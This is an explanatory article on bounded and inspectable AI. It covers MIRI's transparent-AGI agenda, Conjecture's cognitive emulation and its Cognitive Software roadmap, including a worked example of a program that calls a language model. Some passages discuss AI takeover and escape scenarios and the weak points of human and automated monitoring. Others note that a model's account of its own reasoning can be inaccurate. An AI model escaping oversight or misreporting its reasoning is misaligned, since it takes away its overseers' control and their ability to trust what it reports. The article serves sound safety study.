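# Bounded and inspectable AI built with machine learning: cognitive emulation, guaranteed safe AI and related designs

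## What MIRI wanted to build, and what later researchers changed

Bounded and inspectable AI is a loose label for designs that use machine learning, the method behind today's most capable AI systems, but give their builders some of the knowledge that engineers have in advance about a bridge or a lift, namely how much it can do and why it behaves as it does. Most of the proposals date from 2023 or later. They come from the company Conjecture, academic groups, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had an older and stricter version of this goal. It wanted to build an AI that people would understand because they had designed it to be understood. MIRI stopped making that project its main effort in 2020. This section describes the project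 and the part of it that the later proposals left out.

### Written software and trained networks

Programmers don't write modern AI systems the way they write ordinary software. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) contrasts AI with Microsoft Word, which does what its engineers built it to do. To make a computer add 36 and 59, for example, a programmer can write down the method children learn at school: add the last digits, write the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. If the answer is wrong, someone can read the instructions and find the bad one. Large programs get messy, and there may be no single person who understands all of one, but someone can still work out why each instruction is there.

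Developers make a neural network differently. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights (billions of them in a large language model). The developers choose the shape of the chain and start the weights at random values. To train the network, they feed in a piece of text with the next word hidden, and the network predicts that word. A formula scores how far off the prediction was. The training software then uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the score, adjusts the weights accordingly, and moves on to the next piece of text. This procedure is called gradient descent, and developers run it over a large part of the internet.

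Nobody has to know how to do the task at any point in that loop. The builders only need a way to score answers and a way to adjust the weights. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), a strategy post from Nate Soares's time as MIRI's executive director, compares this to evolution, which produced human intelligence by the same kind of blind hill-climbing. The comparison also carries a warning, because it shows that a process that rewards one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Selection favoured brains that spread their genes, and those brains now enjoy video games and use birth control.

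The weights of a trained model can compute even simple addition in a surprising way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined how one of them adds 36 and 59 in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The model runs two computations in parallel, one that estimates the sum and one that works out the exact last digit, and combines them to get 95. No engineer designed either computation. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1, as people do in the text it learned from, but the network doesn't do that. So asking a system how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out.

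Researchers can see every weight in a model, but the weights aren't labelled with what they do. Working that out was still slow when Anthropic's researchers reported on it in March 2025. On short, simple prompts, their method captured only a fraction of the total computation, and they needed a few hours to understand what it had captured for a prompt of some tens of words. They also warned that some of the mechanisms they saw might be artefacts of their tools.

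People in the field often compare AI development to gardening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's line that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) uses the example of a gardener who watered and weeded a tomato plant but still cannot explain how it works. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disagreed in 2023, telling the US president in a briefing that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the problem of understanding how these models work. Researchers at the leading labs who study the insides of the models denied this. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky recount the episode in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

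### An AI understood because people designed it

MIRI uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI to reliably pursue what its builders intend. Its researchers doubted that anyone could retroactively align a powerful system that nobody had designed. In their first technical agenda, from 2014, they sought "an architecture which is alignable in the first place" (quoted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*).

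The fullest statement of what they hoped somebody would build is, oddly, in a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have had to come first:

- Humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what a good long-run future is, without having to decide in a hurry.
- Before that, someone has to end the "acute risk period", the years in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) could cause an existential catastrophe.
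- Ending it takes some new technology that reduces the risk.
- The likeliest way to get that technology in time is to have AGI systems carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
- This requires a "minimal aligned AGI".
- Building one requires a careful, security-minded project with a large enough lead to spend time on safety, whose developers understand how their system works.
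- That understanding requires steering early on towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

This list was MIRI's guess at how events would have gone if they went well, not a plan for its own work. MIRI saw its research as relevant to the last item.

Ending the acute risk period is the most unusual idea in the chain, and it makes the rest demanding. If one group can build AGI, others will probably do so soon, and any of them might build it badly, so a careful group that makes a safe AI and leaves it idle has solved very little. It has to use the AI for some decisive task that stops the next, less careful project from ending in disaster. MIRI's circle came to call this a "pivotal act".

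Yudkowsky proposed choosing the task by a "principle of minimality". Out of all the acts that would be enough, developers should choose the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI. That act may not look the tamest from outside. The same rule applies within the system. If it is risky for an AI to search for strategies across every domain, its designers might limit routine searches to a single domain and make wider searches rare, visible to the programmers and subject to permission and checking.

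This leads to the idea of a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with the fewest capabilities that will do the job. Some readers took the term to mean a minimally aligned AGI, so MIRI added a correction in which Rob Bensinger explained that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities to the bare minimum. Each extra ability is another thing that must be aligned and could fail. MIRI's staff also did not want anyone to rely on the system staying weak. They wanted a design that would work, or fail safely, even if the AI turned out much smarter than its builders expected. They preferred a system that never searches for solutions to problems its builders do not want solved over one that searches but lacks the computing power to find them.

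Limiting an AI to the minimum capability it needs helps less if that minimum is already enough to do enormous harm, and it may be. Yudkowsky himself has pressed this serious difficulty hardest. As he put it in 2022, a sponge is perfectly safe but does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. To illustrate the level of power he had in mind, he gave the example of an AI able to destroy every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI, though he added that he was not recommending this. He thinks no act is both weak enough to be safe by default and strong enough to matter. In 2017, MIRI had sounded more hopeful about the "reasonably small set" of tasks that would suffice, but it too expected aligning the system to be highly difficult.

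This is why the 2017 text puts so much emphasis on understanding. MIRI asked for a "strong white-boxed system understanding". In MIRI's view, developers should know how their system breaks a problem into parts, what kind of problem each part is working on, and how the parts interact. They should be able to account for all of the computation that is powerful enough to matter, much as the makers of secure software can explain simply why it has no unforeseen holes. They should state the assumptions behind that account and check them. They should also change the system only in ways that keep the account valid, which rules out the common engineering practice of keeping a change just because it improves the results. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to be alignable after the fact without delays of several years.

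### The attempt to replace gradient descent

One theme of MIRI's response, described in the 2018 update, was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. Soares judged that an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its robustness. He did not expect the new methods to be faster or more efficient than machine learning, but they had to apply as widely as gradient descent does, and for some of the same reasons.

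Soares described parts of cognition that could be transparent as cognition without the researchers returning to the hand-written rules of early AI or entirely giving up processing that does not use explicit symbols. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like to reason mathematically about programs.

Soares used interval arithmetic as an analogy for the kind of knowledge he was after. When a computer takes a square root, it usually returns one number with a small error of unknown size. In interval arithmetic, the program takes a lower and an upper bound and returns a lower and an upper bound, so for an input between 8.9 and 9.1 the answer lies between 2.98 and 3.02. This is no faster, and the only reason to do it is to be sure that the error is no larger than the user assumed. Soares hoped that insights about alignment might be similar, useful for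 safety but no help to anyone racing to build AI. He could not rule out that they would speed up AI instead, as probability theory had contributed to machine learning, and this was one reason MIRI decided to keep most new results private by default.

The secrecy makes the programme hard for outsiders to judge. Soares conceded that, for now, the case for it rested on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He also said that the new algorithms would not be able to recognise pictures of cats any time soon.

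In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project to find foundations for alignable AI without gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He gave slow progress against a deadline as part of the reason, but could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. The statement covered only the work that MIRI had begun in 2017. Mathematical research on agency and on reasoning under uncertainty continued, and some staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other people's alignment proposals. By the time of MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), they had made public communication and policy their top priority because they had come to think that governments might be more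 likely to halt frontier AI than researchers were to solve alignment in time. MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus only until about 2022, though it still supports a small amount of in-house alignment work.

### Bounded and inspectable

MIRI's ideal combines two properties that later researchers have tended to pursue separately. A system is bounded if people know a limit on its possible abilities or effects before they run it. A system is inspectable if people can read and check its reasons for an output. A weak or well-behaved system may have neither property. Failing a test of dangerous skills today doesn't make a model bounded, because nobody has shown that it must fail. A model can also give a tidy explanation without being inspectable, because the explanation may not describe how it reached its output, as with Claude's account of its own arithmetic.

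A system can be bounded without being inspectable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses its moves with the help of trained neural networks, and nobody can tell from the weights why it prefers one move to another. But it reasons only about a Go board and produces only moves. Soares used it as an example in 2018 and said there is no need to worry about such a program taking over the world, even on an implausibly large computer. He also admitted that he could not say precisely why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits counts as a representation of the world and a chessboard does not. Bounding a Go player is easy because the rules of the game already limit it, but someone has to design equivalent limits for a general system.

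The opposite case is a short script that checks a mailbox every minute and runs whatever it finds there as a command on the computer. Any programmer can read the whole script, and each action has a complete and checkable reason, which is that a message arrived and the script ran it. Yet understanding the script perfectly does not limit what it might do. Depending on who writes to it, it could delete every file on the machine or send money abroad.

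Later researchers who wanted these properties mostly kept learned components in their designs, because general learning methods have tended to outperform hand-built ones. They looked for ways to make AI safe without replacing gradient descent. Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal restricts the learned part to human-like reasoning steps that people can follow. Guaranteed safe AI designs allow the learned part to be opaque, but add an explicit mathematical model of the world and a verifier, which checks the system against a written standard of acceptable effects. Other researchers train a network first and then extract the algorithm it has learned as ordinary code. Bengio's Scientist AI keeps a large learned predictor but removes its goals, so that it estimates what is true without trying to bring anything about.

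## Cognitive emulation: restricting AI to human-like reasoning

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, comes from Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded to work on alignment. The central text is Conjecture's short post *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023). Conjecture wanted to build systems whose abilities people can predict and limit, which it considered far simpler than aligning an AGI and a useful step towards doing so. It argued against end-to-end systems, in which one trained network does the whole task with no readable parts in between.

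The post describes at length what a CoEm should be like but includes almost nothing about how to build one. Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to make the most powerful and general AI they could. It did not claim that the ideas were original, and it listed MIRI among those who had proposed similar ones.

### The logic of thought

The economist Robin Hanson had already used "emulation" for simulations of physical human brains, which he calls "ems", but Conjecture's meaning is closer to the one programmers use. An emulator that lets a modern laptop run games written for a 1980s console responds to the game's instructions as the console would, without simulating the console's circuits. A CoEm would similarly reproduce the steps of a person's reasoning, and Conjecture allows either a neural network or ordinary code to carry out each step.

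A cognitive emulation (CoEm) should produce what a human mind would logically produce, without leaks. An emulation leaks if the underlying machinery does things that the description of its reasoning leaves out.

The reasons to trust a brain simulation and a CoEm would therefore differ. Some people, including Yudkowsky, consider uploaded humans a relatively safe kind of AGI because they trust the copying process. A faithful copy will act like the person, although nobody could understand how it works. Conjecture wanted people to be able to understand the CoEm itself.

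The slogan of cognitive emulation was a system "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A strong human player considers a handful of moves, rejects one because it exposes the king, prefers another because it wins a pawn, and can explain those reasons to a student. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned which positions tend to win by playing against itself, and stores that knowledge in its weights. All three might play the same move, so someone who sees only the move can't tell which kind of player chose it or how that player will handle an unusual position. If the player reasons as humans do, a coach knows roughly what sort of mistake to expect.

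### Recording where the Magic is

Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when nobody understands how or why it works. This includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Developers usually get new abilities by adding Magic, training a bigger network with more computing power and seeing what it can do. Conjecture instead wanted its engineers to use as little Magic as possible and to record where and why they used it, though it accepted that many useful functions would need some.

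This record is modeled on a feature of the programming language Rust. Many security holes come from programs that read or write memory they shouldn't. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could do this. When a programmer needs an operation that the compiler can't check, they have to put it in a block marked "unsafe". If the program later corrupts its memory, a reviewer knows to start with those blocks. A CoEm would have similar marks around its learned components.

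The comparison with Rust explains Conjecture's aim better than it explains how to achieve it. Rust's marks are useful because the compiler rejects dangerous code that lacks one, but Conjecture named no tool that would reject unmarked Magic. A faulty unsafe block can also corrupt data anywhere else in a Rust program, even though it is marked. Similarly, a marked learned component could pass a subtly bad plan to well-understood code, which would then carry it out.

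### The human range and the swap test

Conjecture hoped that this understanding would let developers limit a system's abilities. Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they can't tell from that trend which skills will appear. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. If developers knew how each ability arises, they could keep a system within the range of human abilities and notice when it was about to exceed that range.

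Conjecture chose that range because it is familiar. It argued that laws and institutions assume nobody's abilities are far beyond everyone else's, and that an AGI might break this assumption. It did not claim that humans are inherently safe. Leahy later used Superman as an example, saying that if Superman moved in and turned out not to be nice, society could do nothing about it.

In a comment on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked why companies are racing to build dangerous AI if people know how to build safe institutions out of humans. Conjecture had given that race as its reason for withholding the details. Another reader offered the limited defence that food companies no longer routinely and knowingly put poison in food, as they did in Victorian times.

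The swap test for CoEms is that any safety scheme involving people should keep working much as before when CoEms replace the people. Conjecture called this a good litmus test for whether a developer is really building CoEms or only "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

A cognitive emulation (CoEm) could reason like a human and still weaken safeguards designed for humans. Suppose a company requires one employee to prepare large payments and a second to approve them. The rule works partly because two people seldom make the same mistake, and partly because both fear prison. Two copies of one CoEm would tend to make the same mistakes, and the threat of prison would not deter them. The rule would therefore protect the company less, even if each copy reasoned exactly like a careful accountant. Conjecture partly anticipated this in a footnote that adds emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints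 to the ones that law takes for granted.

The last part of the proposal, however, removes those constraints. Conjecture wanted CoEms to be retargetable, meaning that people can direct them to many different tasks. Humans are retargetable to some degree. Workers do all sorts of jobs for pay, and speedrunners put enormous effort into the arbitrary goal of finishing a video game as fast as possible. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like cognition, and thought that builders could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires.

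*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (March 2023) asks how retargetable people are. Pay or pressure usually changes what people do without changing what they want, and it is hard to see how anyone could change the goals of someone equally clever and powerful. A CoEm with no goals of its own would avoid this problem, but nobody has ever met a human who reasons but has no desires, so the long experience with humans that Conjecture relies on is no guide here.

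### What the systems were for

Conjecture expected people to use CoEms to speed up research, especially on alignment methods for AI far smarter than humans, and so end the acute risk period before anyone deployed the first AGI. It did not expect anyone to leave a CoEm unsupervised to look after humanity. A CoEm would serve the purpose that MIRI had given to a minimal aligned AGI, but would not itself be aligned.

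Leahy acknowledged that an aligned AI would refuse a request to shoot its user in the foot and bring flowers instead, while a CoEm would take off the whole leg. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) described this tradeoff as exchanging the risk of misalignment for the risk of misuse.

Leahy described the wider plan in April on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a critical post from the same month, quotes the main passages. Under this plan, Conjecture would use a CoEm to produce huge amounts of economic value, then trade with everybody, giving them what they wanted if they agreed not to build AGI. It would also join with one or more national governments to keep the system secure. The safety Leahy promised depended on a responsible user following an exact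 protocol.

### What a user would see

Leahy describes a finished system most clearly in his June 2023 interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* If someone who can't program asks GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for a program, they get code but no assurance about what it does. They can ask for an explanation, but it may be no more accurate than Claude's claim to have carried the 1, and if they delete it and ask again, they will often get a different one.

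A CoEm would return the program together with what Leahy called a causal trace, a record of the steps that actually led to it. The user could inspect any step and ask why the system made that decision and what fact or inference the decision was based on.

Leahy offers his own computer as evidence that this is possible. He doesn't know how most of it works, but the thousands of people who made it had to explain their parts to one another. With enough time and cooperation, he could follow an unbroken chain of their explanations from the operating system's code to the processor's blueprint and the physics of transistors. He would find no part that the engineers had simply taken from a black box.

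This argument shows that people can build very complicated things in steps that other people can check. Conjecture also needs a machine made of such steps to be as capable as the engineers were. The argument doesn't establish that, and the engineers did their thinking with brains that nobody can read.

According to the July introduction, Conjecture would avoid ever-larger models, autonomous agents and swarms of agents, and big black boxes. It would also avoid using gradient descent to train a system's whole behaviour from input to action, although it considered gradient descent a fine way to learn about the world. Its engineers would break a human way of doing a task into explicit steps and give each step the most specific model or module that can do it. They would collect the results in a library of "macros", with a person in the loop when the system needs a new one. The learned components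 in a CoEm are thus mostly language models that handle single steps, and the part that people understand is the plan connecting them. By December 2024 Conjecture was calling its approach "Cognitive Software".

### Intuition

Greenberg objected to the laptop argument, pointing out that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain, and that their reasoning becomes readable later, when they have to defend a result to colleagues. Leahy largely agreed. He said that reproducing intuition cleanly might take 50 years of research, and proposed leaving intuition to language models, which already "capture most of the things we care about".

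He thought that the rest could stay readable because of how people cooperate. He sees intuition as countless tiny rules of thumb applied to very rich signals, which people have to compress into language to share. Language carries little information at a time, and people can keep only about seven things in mind at once and need paper for a long sum. Any method that works across a whole institution must therefore be simple enough to communicate within these limits. Leahy believes that most science and engineering happens on paper and between people, and that the lone genius gets too much credit.

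Chess, Conjecture's own example, is a bad case for cognitive emulation. One reader of the post, a player rated around 1400, reported looking only a few moves ahead, no deeper than as a beginner. The player attributed their skill almost entirely to a feeling for good positions, which came from practice and couldn't be taught in words, and said AlphaZero seemed to play the way people do. If that is right, a program that is good at chess for human reasons will get most of its skill from Magic, Conjecture's term for computation nobody understands.

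Software and mathematics suit Conjecture's approach better, because a person can check a finished proof without knowing what inspired it. Deciding which theorem is worth a year's work is harder to check, as is choosing a chess move. How much of a CoEm could be readable probably varies a lot by task, and alignment research, the task Conjecture cared about most, includes plenty of both kinds of work.

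Even with a narrow channel, a trace of messages between language models explains the result only if each message means the same thing to the next model as to a human reader and carries no other information. This is the earlier condition about leaks, and Conjecture offered no test for it.

### Whether people are a good model to copy

Humans are not very inspectable. A commenter under Conjecture's post complained that they are also hard to persuade out of fixed beliefs, easy to hijack with the right words, bad at communicating and often unethical, and wanted designers to aim higher from the start. Another commenter, with a background in neuroscience, replied that a CoEm would improve on humans because developers could read and edit every connection, wipe its memory, and run it through the same test thousands of times with small changes. The repeated tests would be an advantage. Reading every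 connection is less useful, since developers can already do this with large language models and still struggle to understand them.

*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* offers a better defence of CoEm. Nobody can prove that a particular person or a large model is safe, but societies have learned from experience how people do harm and roughly how much harm one person can do. This knowledge is statistical and concerns humans, so it applies to a CoEm only as far as the emulation is accurate, including under temptation and stress.

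Conjecture wanted its systems to be as safe as humans, and for the same reasons. One reader pointed out that this seems to require knowing why humans are safe.

### Speed and copies

If Conjecture succeeds and a CoEm reasons exactly like a capable researcher, its owners could, with enough computers, run many copies of it at faster than human speed. A thousand copies at a thousand times human speed would do a million person-years of thinking in one year, though no single step would be superhuman. A commenter under the post described the result as a civilisation with thousands of years in which to plan its escape. On a smaller scale, a reader of the March questions asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the human range.

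It is also unclear where that range ends. Another commenter observed that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its place, and then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. A long enough run of human-like steps might lead to more tricks of that kind, which would look like Magic to the people in charge.

Leahy withdrew the phrase "no smarter than a human" after Greenberg reminded him that Deep Blue was already superhuman at chess. He said instead that a CoEm solves problems the way humans do, though he expected it to outperform people because it doesn't sleep or have emotional problems. He wanted a CoEm to give its user something like the work of a thousand ordinary minds, without making the user a thousand times smarter. As an upper limit, he said a CoEm can't invent a technology that the mathematician John von Neumann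 couldn't have invented.

The safety of CoEms limited to von Neumann's intelligence also depends on how many there are and how long they have. Earlier in the same interview, Leahy had explained the danger of AI by asking Greenberg to imagine a system as clever as von Neumann, with no emotions or mercy, thinking ten times as fast as a person and running in thousands of copies. He thought a thousand such sociopaths were probably enough to destroy the world, or at least start World War III. CoEms would also have no emotions and the same limit on their intelligence.

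The two cases differ, on his account, in agency. A CoEm has no goals of its own and does not act until a person gives it one. But agency is easy to add. AutoGPT, a popular program that spring, ran GPT-4 in a loop in which the model broke a goal into smaller ones, searched the web, read the results and decided what to do next. If someone puts a loop like that around a CoEm and tells it to build nanotechnology, Leahy said, "you die". In April he had also expected that making a CoEm superhumanly intelligent would be straightforward, a matter of "changing variables", and just as deadly.

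So the bound is partly a rule for users to follow. Conjecture acknowledged this in a footnote to its claim that CoEms would limit systems to safe levels of intelligence, correcting "limit" to "allow the user to limit". For a careful owner, that could still be much better than a model whose dangerous abilities come as a surprise. But the bound is weaker than the limit on a Go program, which cannot send an email whatever its owner does.

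The July rules against autonomous agents and swarms partly address the objection because they keep a person in the loop. But this limits the work to the speed at which a person can read, and nobody will get through the traces of a million person-years of reasoning, however clear each line is. Leahy conceded that even the chain behind one laptop would take far too much work to follow in most situations. Users could read a sample, as auditors do, but Conjecture did not work out how large a sample would be enough.

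### Too slow to compete

Conjecture agreed that its path to AGI is the slower one, and it again used chess programs as the comparison. Deep Blue needed a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some sense simpler.

Several commenters doubted that CoEms could arrive in time. One said that building a CoEm is harder than building any other AGI, and that the plan resembles the AI research of the decades before deep learning, which got nowhere until people switched to Magic. This commenter expected some other system to be the first that can really help with alignment, and thought the step from there to a very dangerous system was probably too small for CoEms to catch up. Another commenter thought brain-like AGI was a good bet, but saw a big risk that mainstream machine learning would become dangerous before anybody finished it. This commenter also wanted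 people to work on delaying dangerous AGI, and complained that the post did not mention this. A third would have liked the project much more if it had started seven years earlier.

A supporter cited the sequencing of the human genome, in which a rival project using a completely different technology started about seven years after the first and finished at roughly the same time. But the rival caught up because its method was faster, and Conjecture says its own method is slower.

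Leahy does not seem to have expected CoEms to win an open race. He told Greenberg that he now spent much of his time with policymakers, journalists and the public, and that governments should stop the race to AGI. The three readers had asked in March whether the plan works only if governments forbid training with Magic. Leahy's remarks in June suggest that it needs something close to that. If so, the proposal depends on the success of a political campaign, which would be helped by evidence that the slower approach can work.

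*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* raises the opposite worry, that CoEms might join the race. If other developers heard that the new architecture worked, they would copy it and might leave out the caution. Leahy shared this fear, saying that such a system would need security on the level of a nation state and that researchers should stop publishing, because a leak would be fatal. This secrecy is awkward for a design whose selling point is that people can inspect it, since only Conjecture and its partners in government could do so. Everyone else would have to take its safety on trust, as they do with black boxes now.

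### A method or a wish

One commenter called the post a list of desired properties rather than a research agenda. Another said that it "sounds like a wish", because little of the alignment problem would remain if anyone could follow the instruction "make non-magical, humanlike systems". Three readers asked for an example of one experiment that would count as CoEm research. Conjecture said it would write a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and someone later asked whether it was still coming.

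The criticism of the February post is fair. The July introduction is closer to a method, since an engineer can write down how a person does a task and look for the most specific model that can do each step. Neither text reports an experiment or a measurement, and in June Leahy still referred to a "hypothetical complete CoEm system".

Neither text explains how understanding a system would let someone forecast its future abilities. In an analogy from the March questions, someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same person will be able to do at 30. One of the three readers added that any general reasoner can in principle compute anything, so the practical question is how quickly its errors shrink with experience. That rate looks about as hard to predict for a readable system as for an unreadable one.

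A CoEm made of separate modules has a similar difficulty even if it never learns anything new, because combining modules can produce abilities that none of them has alone. As a commenter on the February post argued, splitting an AI into components does not by itself make it interpretable or robust, and designers have to demonstrate those properties for each architecture. Conjecture would have to show that modules its engineers understand individually can't do something unexpected together.

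## AI systems written as programs that call a language model

Conjecture came closer to publishing a method in December 2024. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) sets out five phases of work, ending with cognitive emulation, the most speculative. The earlier phases address the simpler problem of how to write ordinary software that uses a language model for some steps and that its owners can still understand after it has grown. Leahy later said he was most confident in the first three phases.

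Leahy and Alfour start from instructions that a manager can write on a sheet of paper and give to an intern. Most companies run on such instructions, and until recently no computer could follow them. Language models can, up to a point, but Leahy and Alfour dislike how developers get them to do it. When an answer is wrong, the developer rewords the request or trains on more data, then checks whether scores on a set of test questions went up. Raising one score often lowers another, and nobody can tell in advance which.

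Leahy and Alfour compare this with a former Oracle employee's description of the company's database. It has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that interact in undocumented ways, and each time an engineer changes a line, the company has to run millions of tests, which takes days. They think AI development is worse, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one part at a time.

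### One line of code

Their remedy begins with a hosting service called Tactics. A "tactic" is a small program, and it can be as short as the example they give:

```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
```

The program sends the text in quotation marks to a language model and stores the reply as `selected_animal`. It can then use the reply like any other word, for instance to look up a picture. Once someone has written a tactic, other programs can call it over the web. The service also handles logins, the database and spreading the work over many machines, and lets developers switch from one company's model to another's. Conjecture built it because its researchers kept losing more time to infrastructure than to bad ideas.

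Most of this is convenience, but whether the model or the program controls the next step matters for inspection. In an agent such as AutoGPT, the model's output determines each step and ordinary programs serve as tools, whereas in a tactic the program sets the steps and calls the model for one thing at a time. One weakness is that switching models can change the result of every call without changing the code, so a reviewer who approved the code last month may not have approved how it behaves today.

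### A repair request, from email to plumber

Suppose a housing association wants help with repair requests, which its tenants send by email. A programmer might write something like this (the syntax is invented, in the style of Conjecture's example):

```
address = $do("Copy out the tenant's address.", email)
if address is not on the tenant list: pass to staff and stop
fault = $do("Describe the fault in one sentence.", email)
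urgent = $do("Could this injure someone today? Yes or no.", fault)
if urgent is "yes": call out the duty plumber tonight
otherwise: book the next free weekday slot
reply = $do("Write a short, polite reply giving this time.", fault, time)
show the reply to staff, and send it once they approve
```

A tenant writes, "Sorry to bother you again, it's 14 Mill Lane, there's a bit of water coming in by the kitchen light." The first model call returns "14 Mill Lane", and ordinary code finds that address on the list, as it would every time. The second call returns "Minor water leak in the kitchen", which leaves out the light. The third call receives only that summary and answers "No" when asked whether the problem is urgent. The code books a plumber for Thursday, and the last call writes a friendly reply. A member of staff reads the reply, sees nothing wrong and approves it while water is still running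 into a light fitting.

The program records the input and output of each call, so somebody investigating can find the mistake in about a minute. The email mentions the light but the summary doesn't, and "No" was a reasonable answer to the summary. The programmer can fix this with a small change, either sending the whole email to the step that judges urgency or telling the summary step to keep any mention of electricity or gas. If the association had given a model the email and the single instruction "deal with this", it would have had a wrong booking and perhaps an explanation that the model wrote afterwards.

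The record doesn't show why the second call left out the light, because the cause lies in the model's weights, where nobody can read it. The apology and the words "a bit of" may have made the fault sound trivial, or the model may tend to drop locations from summaries.

Some faults of this kind never show up in a single case. Suppose the model plays down problems that tenants report in poor English. No line of the program mentions English, so no reviewer will find the fault by reading the code. Leahy and Alfour give a similar example. If a Facebook engineer wrote a line of code that made an ethnic minority's posts 10% less popular, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it, but a learned recommendation system can have the same effect without any such line. Splitting a job into steps doesn't remove these faults, but it makes testing for them easier. The association could describe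 the same leak in good and poor English, run the summary step a thousand times on each version and compare the results.

The program does limit the damage. A tenant who has learned to write "someone will get hurt" can get a plumber out tonight, but no wording will make the program refund the rent, because none of its code refunds rent. The ordinary code sets this limit, which holds however capable the model is, as long as the model can act only through that code.

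### Before, during and after a run

Leahy and Alfour name three points for inspecting such a system. Before a run, a reviewer reads the code. In the repair program, the reviewer would notice that staff approve every reply but nobody approves an emergency call-out, and could decide whether that is acceptable. During a run, a monitor can pause the program, for example if it has called out twenty plumbers in one night. After a run, an investigator reads the trace, as in the kitchen light case.

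The staff member in the example did not catch the error because the program asked for approval of the reply, and the reply was fine. A human check works only at a step where a person can see the error, so someone has to guess in advance where errors will appear. Leahy and Alfour want to speed up inspection by using AI to automate checks that experts have already worked out. That would save people a great deal of reading, but an AI reviewer is another model call, and part of its process is also hidden.

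They also wanted better tools, such as debuggers that step backwards through a run or follow several possible runs at once. Conjecture said it had already built "neural debuggers", which help a programmer fix a prompt by examining activity inside the network, including its attention patterns (roughly, which earlier words the network draws on as it produces the next). Such a tool might show that the network made little use of the word "light" in the summary step. The neural debuggers were not ready for release, and the roadmap gives no results from them.

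### A language built around model calls

Conjecture also wrote its own programming language, CTAC (Cognitive TACtics), which is about halfway between a normal programming language and a set of written prompts. Leahy and Alfour said they worked on it because they think programming language designers already work on the same problem as alignment, which is how a person can tell a computer what they want and actually get it. People often describe alignment as an almost philosophical problem instead.

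Conjecture followed the example of Ltac, a language for writing proofs in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ltac's `try` command attempts a proof step and, if the step fails, restores the proof to its earlier state. In most languages a programmer would have to save and restore the state of the whole program by hand. Conjecture wanted equally short commands for common uses of a language model, such as applying a tactic to twenty websites and combining the results, or picking the most relevant tactic for a situation. Another command would review the latest part of a run and, if something seemed wrong, pause until a human had checked it. Conjecture was also considering `reflect`, with which a program would write notes on its own recent trace, and `reify`, which would turn a successful trace into a new tactic.

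The comparison with Coq makes CTAC look better than it is. `try` works because Coq can determine with certainty whether a step has failed. In the repair program, the summary step returned a fluent sentence that was wrong because of what it left out, and the computer detected no failure. A language can make it easy to undo a bad step, but something still has to detect it. The program also can't undo some effects, such as a sent email.

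Conjecture built its own language instead of offering these features as an add-on to a popular one, partly to avoid inheriting decades of accumulated mess and partly so that it could add a new command directly to the interpreter, the software that runs CTAC programs. In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour still called CTAC an early proof of concept, far from complete.

### Growing by adding code

A system that handles repairs will soon have to handle complaints, rent queries and lost keys as well. Leahy and Alfour wanted to do this by adding more programs that people can read around the same network, instead of training a bigger one. They call this horizontal scaling, and it was inspired by Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build with them.

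Voyager plays Minecraft by prompting GPT-4 to write short JavaScript programs, which then act in the game. Voyager's designers called these programs "skills". Each skill, such as one for crafting a chest, goes into a library, where later skills can use it. The library grows as the tasks get harder. Whatever Voyager has learned about the game is therefore in files that a person can open, and deleting a file removes the skill. Leahy and Alfour call any system that learns in this way a Crystalline Learning System, because it turns its learning into separate pieces of code instead of spreading it through the weights.

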